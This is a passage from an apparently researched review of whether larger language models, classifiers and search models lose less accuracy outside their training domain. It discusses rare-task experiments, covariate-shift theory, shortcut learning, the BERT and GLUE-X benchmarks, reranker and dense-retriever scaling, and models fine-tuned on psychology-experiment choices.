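A task that is ten times rarer needs a model about 3.2 times as wide. In Huang and colleagues' language models, doubling the width from 2,048 to 4,096 raised the parameter count from 1.28 to 4.71 billion, so a model 3.2 times as wide would have roughly ten times the parameters. The extra width a rare task needs depends on how quickly the strengths fall. If they fell as 1/j³, the first two rows would need widths of 5 and 10.

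In the example, the generalisation gap also grows with width before it closes. At width 1, the model is left with 39% of its loss on the common task and 100% on the rare one. At width 9, it has 6% and 100%, and at width 10, 6% and 0%. The gap therefore grows from 61 to 94 points, then closes at once when the rare feature fits. A real model has to handle thousands of rare topics, each with its own critical width, so its average gap would change more smoothly. Still, if two models are both too small for a topic, the larger one could have a wider gap, even if a much larger model would have almost none.

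### The test on real language models

Huang and colleagues then pretrained OLMo language models from scratch on ordinary text, with new tasks mixed in at controlled frequencies. They label the models 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, though the actual counts run from 7 million to 4.71 billion. The models differ mainly in width, though the smallest has 8 layers and the others have 16. Each trained on up to 210 billion tokens, in about 50,000 batches.

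The researchers made up tasks that ordinary text is very unlikely to contain. They picked 100 tokens at random and gave each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two tokens are followed by a label that shows whether the first token's number is smaller. In "Address analyze pony", for example, "pony" means "true". In the addition task, the third token's number is the sum of the first two, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. The researchers used half for training and the other half to test whether the model had learned the rule or only memorised examples.

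The frequencies ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. At one per batch, or one per roughly 4.2 million tokens, a model is trained on 50,000 examples, covering each training pair about ten times. At one every ten batches, it is trained on each pair about once.

When the comparison task appeared 10 to 100 times per batch, models of every size had about the same loss on the task at a given level of general language loss. Larger models reached a given loss with less data, but size had no other effect. At one example per batch, the smaller models levelled off one after another, each at its own loss on the task, while the larger ones kept improving. Larger models also had a lower loss on the task for the same amount of computation, so their advantage did not come from extra computation.

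On addition, only the larger models solved the unseen pairs, and only when the task was frequent enough. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones miss* reports that, overall, only the larger models reliably learned the rarely inserted tasks.

The researchers also checked whether ordinary text interfered with the comparison task. For a group of first-layer neurons that mattered most for the task, they measured the cosine similarity between each training step and the direction that would best improve the task. This is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the model of about 1 billion parameters, the similarity for changes caused by ordinary text was almost exactly 0, with a spread of 0.02. In the model of about 20 million, it was 0.10 with a spread of 0.09, which the researchers put down to random collisions. Ordinary text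 was therefore shifting the weights that the small model needed for the task.

This is good evidence for the mechanism, but much of it comes from models far smaller than those in phone apps. The interference measurements compare about 20 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters. The developer is choosing between 3 and 8 billion, and only the largest OLMo model falls in that range. Huang and colleagues say they did not test larger models or models trained for much longer.

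### Rare tasks, absent tasks and the training mixture

If a task never appears in training, all its features have zero utility, and no width is enough to learn them. The held-out pairs also came from the same two tasks as the training pairs, so they were new examples in a familiar domain. A model that had learned to compare the 100 chosen tokens was never tested on other tokens, or on a different relation between the same ones.

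The result therefore applies to the landlord question mainly through pretraining. A larger model should learn more of the tenancy law in its web corpus, which is a reason to expect a higher tenancy score. This doesn't imply that it would do better in a field missing from the corpus, unless knowledge from other fields carries over. The artificial problem can't be used to test whether knowledge carries over, because its tasks share no features.

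The theory also offers an alternative to adding parameters, which is to raise a task's frequency. Huang and colleagues suggest that this might be a more efficient way to teach the task than enlarging the model. In the worked example, a task with a frequency of 0.001 needs a width of 32. Raising the frequency to 0.01 reduces the required width to 10. At that width the rare feature pushes out the tenth common feature, and the loss on the common task rises by 0.6% of its starting value.

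This sacrifices little when there is one task, but more as the list of tasks grows, because the frequencies have to add up to 1 and each added feature displaces another. For example, Wettig and colleagues' rebalanced topic mixture improved results on school science but somewhat worsened them on common sense. The laboratory also has to know in advance which topics matter, and an app's users may ask about something else. A larger model can learn more of the rare topics without anyone choosing them.

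### When only the inputs change

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, calculated exactly how a very simple network's error depends on its size under covariate shift. The network has one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training sets only the output weights. The inputs are random numbers, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of them, with noise added in training.

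A shift is "hard" in their sense if the new inputs vary most in the directions where the training inputs varied least. In ordinary linear regression, the error is proportional to the average, over all directions, of the new variance divided by the training variance. Suppose half the directions have a variance of 2 in training and the other half 0.5, and the new domain swaps them. The ratios are 0.25 and 4, which average 2.125, so the error more than doubles even though the total variance is the same.

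Tripuraneni and colleagues proved that, under a hard shift, adding hidden units never widens the gap between a network's error in the new domain and its error in the old one, once the network has more hidden units than training examples. The proof also assumes that training doesn't penalise large weights and that the overall scale of the inputs meets some conditions. This is the clearest theoretical support for the claim that larger models lose less performance outside their training domain.

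They also proved that, as the number of units varies, the two errors lie on a straight line whose slope is at least 1 under a hard shift. If the slope is 1.5 and a larger network cuts the error in the training domain from 0.20 to 0.10, its error in the new domain falls by 0.15 and the gap shrinks by 0.05. Earlier work that they cite found a similar pattern in images, where each point of accuracy gained on a standard test came with about 1.7 points on a newly collected version of it. But since every size lies on the same line, no size has any effective robustness relative to the others, and a larger network has a smaller gap here only because its error is lower in both domains.

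It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. A 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a few thousand pharmacy questions has far more weights than examples, which resembles the theorem's setting. Pretraining is different. Huang and colleagues' largest model, for example, had 4.71 billion parameters and about 210 billion training tokens. When a network has fewer hidden units than examples, the straight-line relationship does not hold at all.

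Tuning can also remove the benefit of a larger model. When Tripuraneni and colleagues set the penalty on large weights to suit the new domain, adding units never raised the error there. A developer without data from the new domain can only tune for the training domain, and when they set the penalty that way, the error under a hard shift rose with size over part of the range.

### Shortcuts

Suppose every fine-tuning question containing the word "refund" has the same correct answer, the pharmacy's returns policy. A model can fit these examples by learning that "refund" means the returns policy, and would then give that policy to a tenant asking for a refund of a deposit. A larger model has room for a better rule, but nothing in the training data favours it over the shortcut. Pairs of rules like these, which agree on pharmacy questions but disagree on tenancy questions, make Ben-David and colleagues'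 d large.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that more parameters can make models rely more on misleading cues. They trained image classifiers on two datasets with such cues. One task was to tell whether a person was blond, and few of the blond people were men. The other was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appeared in front of water. The researchers gave extra weight to the rare combinations during training and measured the error on the worst-performing group.

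Larger models had lower average error but higher worst-group error. In the hair-colour task, the narrowest network got 25.6% of the worst group wrong, while networks large enough to fit every training example got more than 60% wrong. In the bird task, a model with 90 random features had the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, compared with at least 42.4% for models that fitted all the training data.

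Sagawa and colleagues argue that a model with enough parameters can memorise exceptions, and that training tends towards the solution that memorises the fewest. A rough count for one of their artificial datasets shows how this favours a shortcut. The misleading cue matches the label in 90% of the 3,000 training examples, so a model that relies on it has to memorise the 300 exceptions. The real signal is noisy enough to point the wrong way about 16% of the time, so a model that relies on it has to memorise about 476 examples. If the cue matched in only half of the examples, relying on it would mean memorising 1,500, and relying on the real signal would take less memorisation. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups so that the cue matched half the time, larger models did better on the worst group too.

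They also proved the effect for a simple linear classifier that can memorise examples using extra inputs of pure noise. When the exceptions are rarer than about one in 2,000 and the real signal is noisy, the worst-group error is at least two-thirds with enough noise inputs. Without noise inputs, it is below a quarter under similar conditions.

Giving the rare groups more weight did not help the large models. In the linear case, once a model fits every example perfectly, giving some examples more weight does not change the final solution. Discarding common examples until the groups were equal in size worked much better. On hair colour, a large model trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1% and about the same average error as the narrowest network trained on all the data. The advice to change the data instead of the model therefore needs qualifying, because changing which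 examples a model sees, as Huang and colleagues did, can work where giving the same examples more weight does not.

These experiments used images, and the models fitted all of their training data, so they are closer to fine-tuning than to pretraining. Later theory supports the idea that shortcuts help in the training domain. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a misleading feature and in-domain test error, so a model can score better on the pharmacy test because it uses the shortcut.

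Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, showed that a model can learn a shortcut even when it is able to represent the correct rule. Their theory assumes that a learner picks the simplest rule that fits the training data, meaning the one with the shortest description. Under this assumption, extra capacity adds little to the standard bound on error within the training domain. Making the set of possible rules a million times larger adds only about 20 bits, the base-2 logarithm of a million, to the bound's complexity term. The bound does not hold outside the training domain, because a shortcut may be simpler than the correct rule.

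One of their examples is recognising strings of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. If the training data contains only strings of up to four characters, the only correct strings are 01 and 0011. A rule that lists these two strings fits all the data and can be shorter than a rule that counts, but it rejects 000111 and every longer correct string.

In the main experiments, small Transformers evaluated nested arithmetic expressions whose answers were single digits. One model read the whole written calculation, while another, with the same six-layer architecture, read only the part of the problem it was currently solving. Both were almost perfect on calculations up to the training limit of 595 tokens. On calculations up to 25% longer than that, the model that read everything scored 79.0% and the other scored 99.3%. On calculations more than one and a half times the limit, the model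 that read everything scored between 6% and 14%, about the same as guessing a digit at random.

Long calculations could be hard for other reasons, so Yang and colleagues also planted six shortcuts in the training data. In one, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer. The model that read everything scored at least 99.7% in-domain on all six. Once the shortcut no longer matched the answer, its score fell to 0.3% to 14.7%, and 70% to 99% of its answers were the ones the shortcut gave. The other model could not see the shortcuts and scored 86.0% to 99.7%.

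Yang and colleagues did not vary model size, so their results do not show whether a larger model would rely less on shortcuts. In the string example, though, training on longer strings would solve the problem at any model size, because each new length adds a string to the list until the list takes longer to describe than the counting rule.

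## Classifiers and search models trained in one domain and tested in others

Theory gives reasons why a larger model might lose less performance outside its training domain and reasons why it might lose more, so only experiments can settle the question. Researchers usually fine-tune several sizes of one pretrained model on the same dataset, then test them without further training on datasets from other domains. They choose settings such as the learning rate using only held-out examples from the training domain. Models of one family normally share their pretraining text and method, so they differ mainly in size, whereas models from different families can differ in all three.

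Most such experiments used classifiers, which pick an answer from a fixed list, or search models, which rank documents by relevance to a query. The classifier studies date mainly from 2020 to 2023. Their fine-tuned models had at most about 770 million parameters, so they cover only the lower part of what counts as compact today.

### Larger BERT models

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) created domain shifts from seven datasets, either by splitting a dataset or by pairing two similar ones. For example, they paired single sentences from professional film critics (SST-2) with full-length reviews by ordinary viewers (IMDb). They split restaurant reviews by cuisine, product reviews by category, and questions about news articles by publisher.

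The size comparison rests mainly on BERT, which has a Base version with 109 million parameters and a Large version with 335 million. Trained on the critics' sentences, BERT Base scored 91.9% on them and 87.5% on the viewers' reviews, while BERT Large scored 93.6% and 88.3%. The larger model was better on both, but its accuracy fell more between them, by 5.3 points against 4.4. On a task that involves rating how similar two sentences are in meaning, BERT Large scored lower than BERT Base outside the training domain. After training on news headlines, it scored 63.6 on sentence pairs from another news source, against 69.9 for BERT Base.

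Larger versions of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, did not have smaller gaps either. Hendrycks and colleagues contrasted this with image classifiers, where larger networks do have smaller gaps.

RoBERTa Large, with 355 million parameters, is almost the same size as BERT Large, but its developers pretrained it on more text. It lost only 2.8 points between the two kinds of film review. Hendrycks and colleagues took this as a sign that more varied pretraining data helps. They also noted that data cannot be the whole explanation, because models built on the older GloVe word vectors were much less robust, even though GloVe was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on roughly 3 billion.

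Some changes of domain hardly changed scores at any model size. For example, BERT Base, trained to judge inferences between sentences from telephone conversations, scored 81.4% on telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

### A harder test or a real loss

Researchers can check whether a new test is simply harder by training a copy of the model on the new domain. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, built two measures around this check:

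source drop = score in the training domain − score in the new domain

target drop = score of a copy trained on the new domain − score in the new domain

In the pharmacy and tenancy example, the large model's source drop is 22 points and its target drop is 5.

If researchers train and test on every domain in turn, difficulty cancels out on average, because each domain appears equally often as the source and as the target. Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with three invented domains, A, B and C, on which a model scores 90, 80 and 70 when it trains and tests on the same one:

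| Trained on | Tested on | Score | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 75 | 15 | 5 |
| A | C | 75 | 15 | −5 |
| B | A | 95 | −15 | −5 |
| B | C | 65 | 15 | 5 |
| C | A | 80 | −10 | 10 |
| C | B | 75 | −5 | 5 |
| Average | | 77.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A study that tested only moves to a harder domain (A to B, A to C and B to C) would find an average source drop of 15 points. The average target drop for the same three moves is 1.7 points.

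Averaging over both directions of transfer also removes an apparent gap between DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter model distilled from BERT, and BERT Base in some of Hendrycks and colleagues' results. When trained on questions about CNN articles and tested on questions about Daily Mail articles, DistilBERT lost 10.2 points and BERT Base lost 6.6, which alone would suggest that distillation harms robustness. In the opposite direction, DistilBERT gained 7.2 points and BERT Base gained 3.6. The Daily Mail questions were harder for both models, and each lost 1.5 points on average over the two directions. DistilBERT still did slightly worse on the inference data, where it lost 1.9 points on letters while BERT Base gained 0.9.

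Averaging both directions for the other pairs gives a fairer comparison of sizes. The table shows the average loss in points:

| Pair of domains | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics' and viewers' film reviews | 4.3 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Captions of images and of videos | 4.5 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Headlines and other news sentences | 11.5 | 17.3 | 9.4 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 1.5 | 1.6 | −0.4 |

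BERT Large lost more than BERT Base on all four pairs, but on three of them the difference was half a point or less. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report the spread between training runs, so differences that small could be chance. Their conclusion that a larger BERT doesn't lose less still holds, but the evidence that it loses more comes almost entirely from one pair.

Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 domain shifts with 21 models. They used seven tasks, each with five or six domains and the same amount of labelled data in every domain. The fine-tuned models had 60 to 737 million parameters. Larger models scored higher both inside and outside the training domain, and their scores also dropped less outside it, mainly in classification.

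This disagrees with the BERT result, but on most tasks there was little loss that a larger model could have reduced. The large fine-tuned models lost 2 to 3 points on average in sentiment analysis, about 1.5 in sentence inference and less than half a point in answering questions about Wikipedia passages. The exception was a task in which the model has to identify what a reviewer is commenting on, such as a laptop's battery, and whether the comment is favourable. The average loss on that task was 22 to 24 points.

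On that task, the best fine-tuned model scored 74.4 inside its domain and 47.2 outside it. GPT-4, with four worked examples and no fine-tuning, scored 51.0 when the examples came from the test domain and 47.9 when they came from another. GPT-4 was far more robust if judged only by the drop in score, but it scored less than a point higher than the fine-tuned model in the new domain.

Calderon and colleagues also found that more fine-tuning data raised scores everywhere but narrowed the gap only in classification. The gap grew in tasks that require writing, such as summarisation. They attributed this to the model becoming more firmly anchored to its training domain.

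They also found that a given model's score in a new domain depended much more on how hard that domain was than on how well the model had done in its own. In sentence inference, the score in the new domain had a correlation of 0.82 with the score of a copy trained on that domain, and −0.28 with the model's score in its original domain. This doesn't contradict the linear relationships other researchers found between in-domain and out-of-domain scores, because those compare many models on one pair of domains. The pharmacy score can help the developer choose between two models, but it is a poor guide to whether tenancy or tax will go worse. A few labelled questions from each subject would be a better guide.

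### Nineteen models on one set of tests

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares many model families. It keeps the training data of GLUE, a standard collection of English language tasks, and adds 15 test datasets from other sources for eight of those tasks. The table lists average scores for ten of the 19 models, ordered by size. The gaps in points are calculated from those averages.

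| Model | Parameters (millions) | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT Base | 12 | 82.6 | 65.3 | 17.3 | 20.9% |
| ELECTRA Small | 13 | 81.5 | 65.1 | 16.4 | 20.2% |
| T5 Small | 61 | 80.4 | 65.4 | 14.9 | 18.6% |
| DistilBERT | 66 | 80.2 | 61.9 | 18.3 | 22.8% |
| ELECTRA Base | 109 | 85.9 | 67.8 | 18.1 | 21.1% |
| BERT Base | 109 | 82.1 | 64.1 | 18.0 | 21.9% |
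| T5 Base | 223 | 85.9 | 70.1 | 15.9 | 18.5% |
| ELECTRA Large | 334 | 89.2 | 74.6 | 14.6 | 16.3% |
| BERT Large | 335 | 83.3 | 65.8 | 17.5 | 21.0% |
| T5 Large | 738 | 87.7 | 72.8 | 14.9 | 17.0% |

In each of the seven families with more than one size, the largest model had the highest out-of-domain score and the smallest relative gap. The gap in points varied less consistently with size. T5 Small and T5 Large both lost 14.9 points, although T5 Large has 12 times the parameters. Its relative gap was smaller only because it started from a higher score.

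The relative gap varied more between model families than within them. ELECTRA Large and BERT Large have nearly the same number of parameters, but their relative gaps differ by 4.6 percentage points, while those of the smallest and largest T5 models differ by 1.6. The GLUE-X team concluded that the type of model may matter more than its size. "Type" includes the pretraining method and data as well as the architecture, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference.

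ALBERT Base, with 12 million parameters, scored 3.4 points higher outside its training domain than DistilBERT, which has 66 million, and it also beat BERT Base. ALBERT reuses one set of weights in all its layers, so it takes up little memory but needs about as much computation as a model with separate weights for each layer.

The gains from larger models varied widely between tasks. Moving from T5 Small to T5 Large raised the average out-of-domain score by 7.4 points, and more than half of that came from two of the eight tasks. The score rose from 64.0 to 81.5 in textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and from 10.6 to 26.3 in judging whether a sentence is grammatical. On one of the two paraphrase tasks, it rose by only one point. The entailment test includes the sentence pairs on which McCoy and colleagues found that identical BERT models could perform very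 differently from one training run to the next, so some of that gain may be due to chance.

The GLUE-X team also gave people brief instructions and a few in-domain examples, then tested them on the same out-of-domain data. People's scores fell by about 8% in relative terms, half as much as the best model's. The tests were therefore somewhat harder than the originals even for people, but the added difficulty accounts for only part of the models' loss.

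In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that the domain changes in earlier studies were often too mild to test robustness, and built a benchmark called BOSS with 20 datasets across five tasks. According to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), each task has one large training dataset, such as Amazon reviews for sentiment, and three out-of-domain datasets. Calderon and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that difficult test sets make models look less robust than they are. Both concerns matter when comparing model sizes. On a mild shift, all sizes may lose almost nothing, which leaves no difference to detect, while on a very hard test a large gap may mostly reflect difficulty. A target drop would separate difficulty from a lack of robustness, but measuring it requires enough labelled data from the new domain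 to train a model.

### Models with equal in-domain scores

A larger model usually scores higher in its training domain, and that alone should raise its score elsewhere. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, removed this effect by comparing models of different sizes at the same in-domain score. Any remaining difference in out-of-domain score is a difference in effective robustness.

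They used five sizes of BERT, from 2 layers with a width of 128 to 24 layers with a width of 1,024. Since it is hard to train two models to exactly the same in-domain score, they trained each size on many subsamples of the training data, from very small to complete, and drew a curve through the results. They then read off each size's out-of-domain score at a given in-domain accuracy, for example 85%. The same runs show sample efficiency, the number of training examples a model needs to reach a given in-domain score.

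Larger models were more sample-efficient on all three tasks. Their average effective robustness was better than that of smaller models in sentiment analysis, but almost the same in sentence inference and in answering questions about a passage. A larger model trained on inference data would therefore still tend to score higher in a new domain, but only by about as much as its in-domain score predicts.

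When the models were trained on the critics' sentences and tested on viewers' film reviews, effective robustness fell as size increased. The training examples were single sentences and the test examples were whole paragraphs. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones on short reviews but not on long ones. This fits Hendrycks and colleagues' figures for the same pair of datasets, where BERT Large had the bigger gap.

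Liu, Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. More pretraining text improved average effective robustness in two of the three tasks, sentiment and inference, whereas more parameters improved it in only one. More pretraining text brought no average improvement in question answering, though models with more pretraining did better on biomedical questions.

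This dependence on the particular test seems to persist in larger models. Boglioni and colleagues found it in sentence inference with models of up to 32 billion parameters, nearly a hundred times the size of BERT Large.

### Rerankers and dual encoders

If the developer's app looks up answers in a library of documents, it also needs a search model. A reranker scores the query together with one document, so it has to run once for every candidate document. A dual encoder (or dense retriever) turns the query and each document into separate vectors (lists of numbers), so the app can compute the document vectors in advance and compare them with the query's vector at search time.

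In *No Parameter Left Behind*, Rosa, Bonifacio and colleagues (2022) tested rerankers of four sizes. Three are versions of monoT5, which is based on T5, and the fourth is MiniLM, a distilled model with 22 million parameters. All four had been fine-tuned on MS MARCO, a collection of queries and 8.8 million passages from the Bing search engine. The researchers tested them without further training on the 18 other collections of the BEIR benchmark, which include biomedical, financial and scientific text. For each query, BM25, a word-matching formula that uses no neural network, picked the candidate documents, and the models ranked them.

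| Model | Parameters | MS MARCO | 18 other collections | Documents per query | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | none | 0.187 | 0.433 | | |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 0.390 | 0.489 | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| monoT5 | 60 million | 0.357 | 0.426 | 1,000 | 2.02 |
| monoT5 | 220 million | 0.381 | 0.478 | 1,000 | 3.00 |
| monoT5 | 3 billion | 0.398 | 0.532 | 1,000 | 14.63 |
| monoT5 | 3 billion | | 0.515 | 50 | 0.73 |

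The two score columns use different measures. The MS MARCO figure is MRR@10, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result, averaged over queries. A query scores zero if its top ten results contain nothing relevant. The other figure is nDCG@10, which credits every relevant result in the top ten, with more credit for higher places, and divides the total by the best possible total. Subtracting one from the other would not give a generalisation gap, so these results can't show directly whether larger models lose less performance outside their training domain.

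Going from 220 million to 3 billion parameters raised the MS MARCO score by 4.5%, from 0.381 to 0.398, and the average score on the other collections by 11.3%, from 0.478 to 0.532. The larger model did better on all 18 collections. The largest increases were on a collection of arguments (ArguAna), a news collection and financial questions.

Parameter count alone does not explain MiniLM's results. It is a tenth the size of the 220-million-parameter model, but beat it on MS MARCO and, on average, on the other collections (0.489 to 0.478). The lead on the other collections depends entirely on ArguAna, where MiniLM scored 0.502 and the larger model 0.195. Without ArguAna, the averages are 0.488 for MiniLM and 0.495 for the larger model, which was ahead on 10 of the 18 collections. Even a tie would be remarkable given the difference in size, and MiniLM was clearly better than the 60-million-parameter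 monoT5, which did slightly worse than BM25 alone.

The 3-billion model took 14.63 seconds to rank 1,000 documents, but only 0.73 seconds to rank the 50 that BM25 had placed highest (last row of the table), close to MiniLM's 0.64 for 1,000. Ranking only those 50, it still scored 0.515, well above MiniLM. A large model that ranks few documents can therefore beat a small one that ranks many in a similar time. Rosa and colleagues measured these times on a data-centre graphics processor with 40 GB of memory. On a phone, the 3-billion model's weights would also take up more than 100 times as much memory as MiniLM's.

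### A power law for small dual encoders

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, reached a different conclusion about size. They fine-tuned BERT-based dual encoders with 0.5 to 82 million parameters on MS MARCO and tested them on BEIR. They also trained Chinese models on a Chinese search dataset and tested them on five others, including medical and shopping queries.

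Their measure was contrastive entropy. The model compares a query with one right passage and 256 randomly chosen wrong ones, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the weight it puts on the right passage. A loss of 0.29 corresponds to a weight of about 75%, and a loss of 0.06 to about 94%. The losses followed a power law in the number of parameters N, leaving out the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors):

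loss = (M/N)^μ + δ

where M, μ and δ are constants fitted to the data. μ sets how fast the loss falls with size, and δ is the loss that remains however large the model gets. For the number of training pairs they fitted a formula of the same form.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues concluded that out-of-domain performance depends more on the amount of training data, and in-domain performance more on model size. They suggested that extra parameters may add weak points that a new domain exposes. Putting the ends of each range into their fitted formulas gives a way to check this:

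| What changes | In-domain loss | Out-of-domain loss |
|---|---|---|
| English, 0.5 to 82 million parameters | 0.28 to 0.06 | 0.29 to 0.06 |
| English, 30,000 to 480,000 training pairs | 0.15 to 0.05 | 0.28 to 0.10 |
| Chinese, 10 to 80 million parameters | 1.13 to 0.46 | 1.63 to 1.22 |
| Chinese, 30,000 to 480,000 training pairs | 1.55 to 0.51 | 2.70 to 0.75 |

The Chinese results fit the conclusion about size, since eight times as many parameters cut the in-domain loss by 59% and the out-of-domain loss by only 25%. The English results do not, because the in-domain and out-of-domain losses have the same exponent (μ = 0.55) and the same floor (δ = 0.05), so their curves are nearly identical. The conclusion about data holds if the drop in loss is measured in points, which was about twice as large out of domain in both languages. As a percentage, the two English losses fell by almost the same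 amount.

The English exponents differ clearly only in a later fit, which combines model size and data size. The size exponent in that fit is 0.38 in-domain and 0.10 for robustness. But "robustness" here is the average of the BEIR loss and the loss under a deliberate attack, in which someone replaces words in a document with synonyms to raise its search ranking. Extra parameters could still help with new subjects even if they do little against such attacks.

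The formulas for data also have problems. The largest model trained on all the data should have roughly the same loss in both formulas, yet for the Chinese out-of-domain tests one gives 1.22 and the other 0.75. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) notes that existing scaling laws for dual encoders assume a model trains on each example only once. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained every model for 10,000 steps, so a model with 30,000 pairs repeated each pair 16 times as often as one with 480,000. Their comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of less repetition.

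They also used their formulas to estimate that improving a 7-billion-parameter retriever by 10% both in and out of domain would take a 175-billion-parameter model and ten times the data. That model would be about 2,000 times the size of the largest one they tested, so the estimate deserves little weight.

### Why the search studies disagree

Rosa and colleagues found that model size mattered more outside the training domain, while Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that it mattered more inside it. The studies differ in model size, architecture, measure and training collection, and any of these might explain the conflicting results.

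The size ranges barely overlap. Most of the models Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested are smaller than MiniLM, while Rosa and colleagues' largest has 3 billion parameters. Size may begin to help more out of domain only in larger models, but the English formulas give no evidence of this. Extended to Rosa and colleagues' range, the formulas predict that going from 220 million to 3 billion parameters would lower both losses from about 0.058 to 0.052, though they may not hold at those sizes.

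Architecture could also matter, since Rosa and colleagues varied the size of rerankers and the others varied the size of dual encoders. Rosa and colleagues found that GTR, a dual encoder also based on T5, improved more slowly with size than monoT5. At 4.8 billion parameters, GTR averaged 0.458 on the 18 collections, against 0.532 for the 3-billion-parameter reranker. They suspected this was because GTR represents every document as a vector of 768 numbers, whatever the size of the model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues fixed their vectors at the same length. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, have since treated vector length as a separate scaling variable.

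Later work shows that the dual-encoder architecture doesn't prevent larger models from doing better. Zeng, Killingback and Zamani (2025), in *Scaling Sparse and Dense Retrieval in Decoder-Only LLMs*, trained search models based on Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on MS MARCO and tested them there and on BEIR. With a contrastive loss like the one Liu, Zhang and colleagues used, larger models did significantly better. With distillation, where the model learns to reproduce another model's scores, all three sizes performed about the same. Distillation may also be part of the reason MiniLM, itself a distilled model, keeps up with much larger rerankers.

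The difference in measures probably matters more. Contrastive entropy tests whether a model can tell the right passage from 256 random ones, most of them unrelated to the query. By 82 million parameters, the English models put about 94% of the weight on the right passage, and most of the remaining loss is the fixed floor. Reranking is much harder, because the model has to order documents that BM25 chose for sharing words with the query. For a question about refunds of a tenancy deposit, it may have to choose among dozens of passages about deposits. Large models can therefore still improve at reranking when their contrastive entropy has almost no room left to fall. Earlier work, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues cite, found that contrastive entropy agrees with the usual ranking scores, but agreement over a wide range of models doesn't guarantee agreement near the floor.

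Differences in how much room each test leaves for improvement would explain most of the results. On MS MARCO, a 110-million-parameter dual encoder, MiniLM and the 3-billion-parameter reranker all score between 0.390 and 0.398, which suggests that they are close to a ceiling. If a model near its ceiling gets better, the improvement shows up mainly on the other collections, as it did for Rosa and colleagues. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that wrong or missing relevance labels may be one source of the floor, the loss that no model can remove. In the Chinese experiment, the floor is 0.96 out of domain and only 0.07 in domain, so the improvement shows up mainly inside the training domain. In the English experiment, the floors are equal, and so are the gains from size.

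## Generative models of different sizes trained on the same data

The models in today's phone apps are generative, meaning they write an answer one token at a time instead of picking a label from a list. Most are also larger than the classifiers that researchers compared between 2020 and 2023. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned fourteen generative models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same data and tested them inside and outside its domain. The models had the unusual task of predicting what people choose in psychology experiments.

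### Predicting people's choices

The training data, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 experiments, all written out as text. Each training example is one person's whole session. In a gambling experiment, for instance, the text records which machine the person picked and what it paid in each round, and the model learns to predict the next pick. Oh and Gobet trained an adapter for each model and counted only errors on the choices, not on the surrounding text.

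The in-domain test used new people in experiments from the training data, and the out-of-domain test used 18 experiments that were not in the training data. The score is the negative log-likelihood in nats, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, averaged over choices. Lower is better. Guessing at random between two options scores 0.693, and a model that gives the person's choice a probability of 60% scores 0.51.

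Sessions are long (median 4,183 tokens), and a model cannot use text beyond its context window, the amount it can take in at once. The older SmolLM2 and OLMo-2 models lost 25.0% and 39.6% of the trials this way, while the others lost 2.5%. In both of those families, the largest model is also the newest and has the longest window, so a comparison of sizes would also reflect differences in age and window length. Oh and Gobet therefore concentrate on five sizes of Qwen3 (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) and three of Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion), which all have the same window.

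| Difference in nats | Familiar experiments | Unseen experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Best to worst of the eight models, fine-tuned | 0.028 | 0.244 |
| Tenfold larger Qwen3, before fine-tuning | 0.062 | 0.118 |
| Tenfold larger Qwen3, after fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Tenfold larger Llama 3, before fine-tuning | 0.177 | 0.204 |
| Tenfold larger Llama 3, after fine-tuning | 0.026 | 0.172 |

Fine-tuning almost removed the advantage of size on familiar experiments but left most of it on unseen ones. The contrast is a little weaker than it appears in the first row, because the in-domain figure leaves out eight experiments, including some in which people typed numbers or recalled words. Over all 46 in-domain experiments, the eight models differed by about 0.06 nats, which is still only a quarter of the difference on unseen experiments.

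On familiar experiments, all fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best untuned one, Qwen3 14B. On unseen experiments, only the fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters did. The fine-tuned 0.6-billion model scored 0.92 there, worse than the untuned 14-billion model's 0.87.

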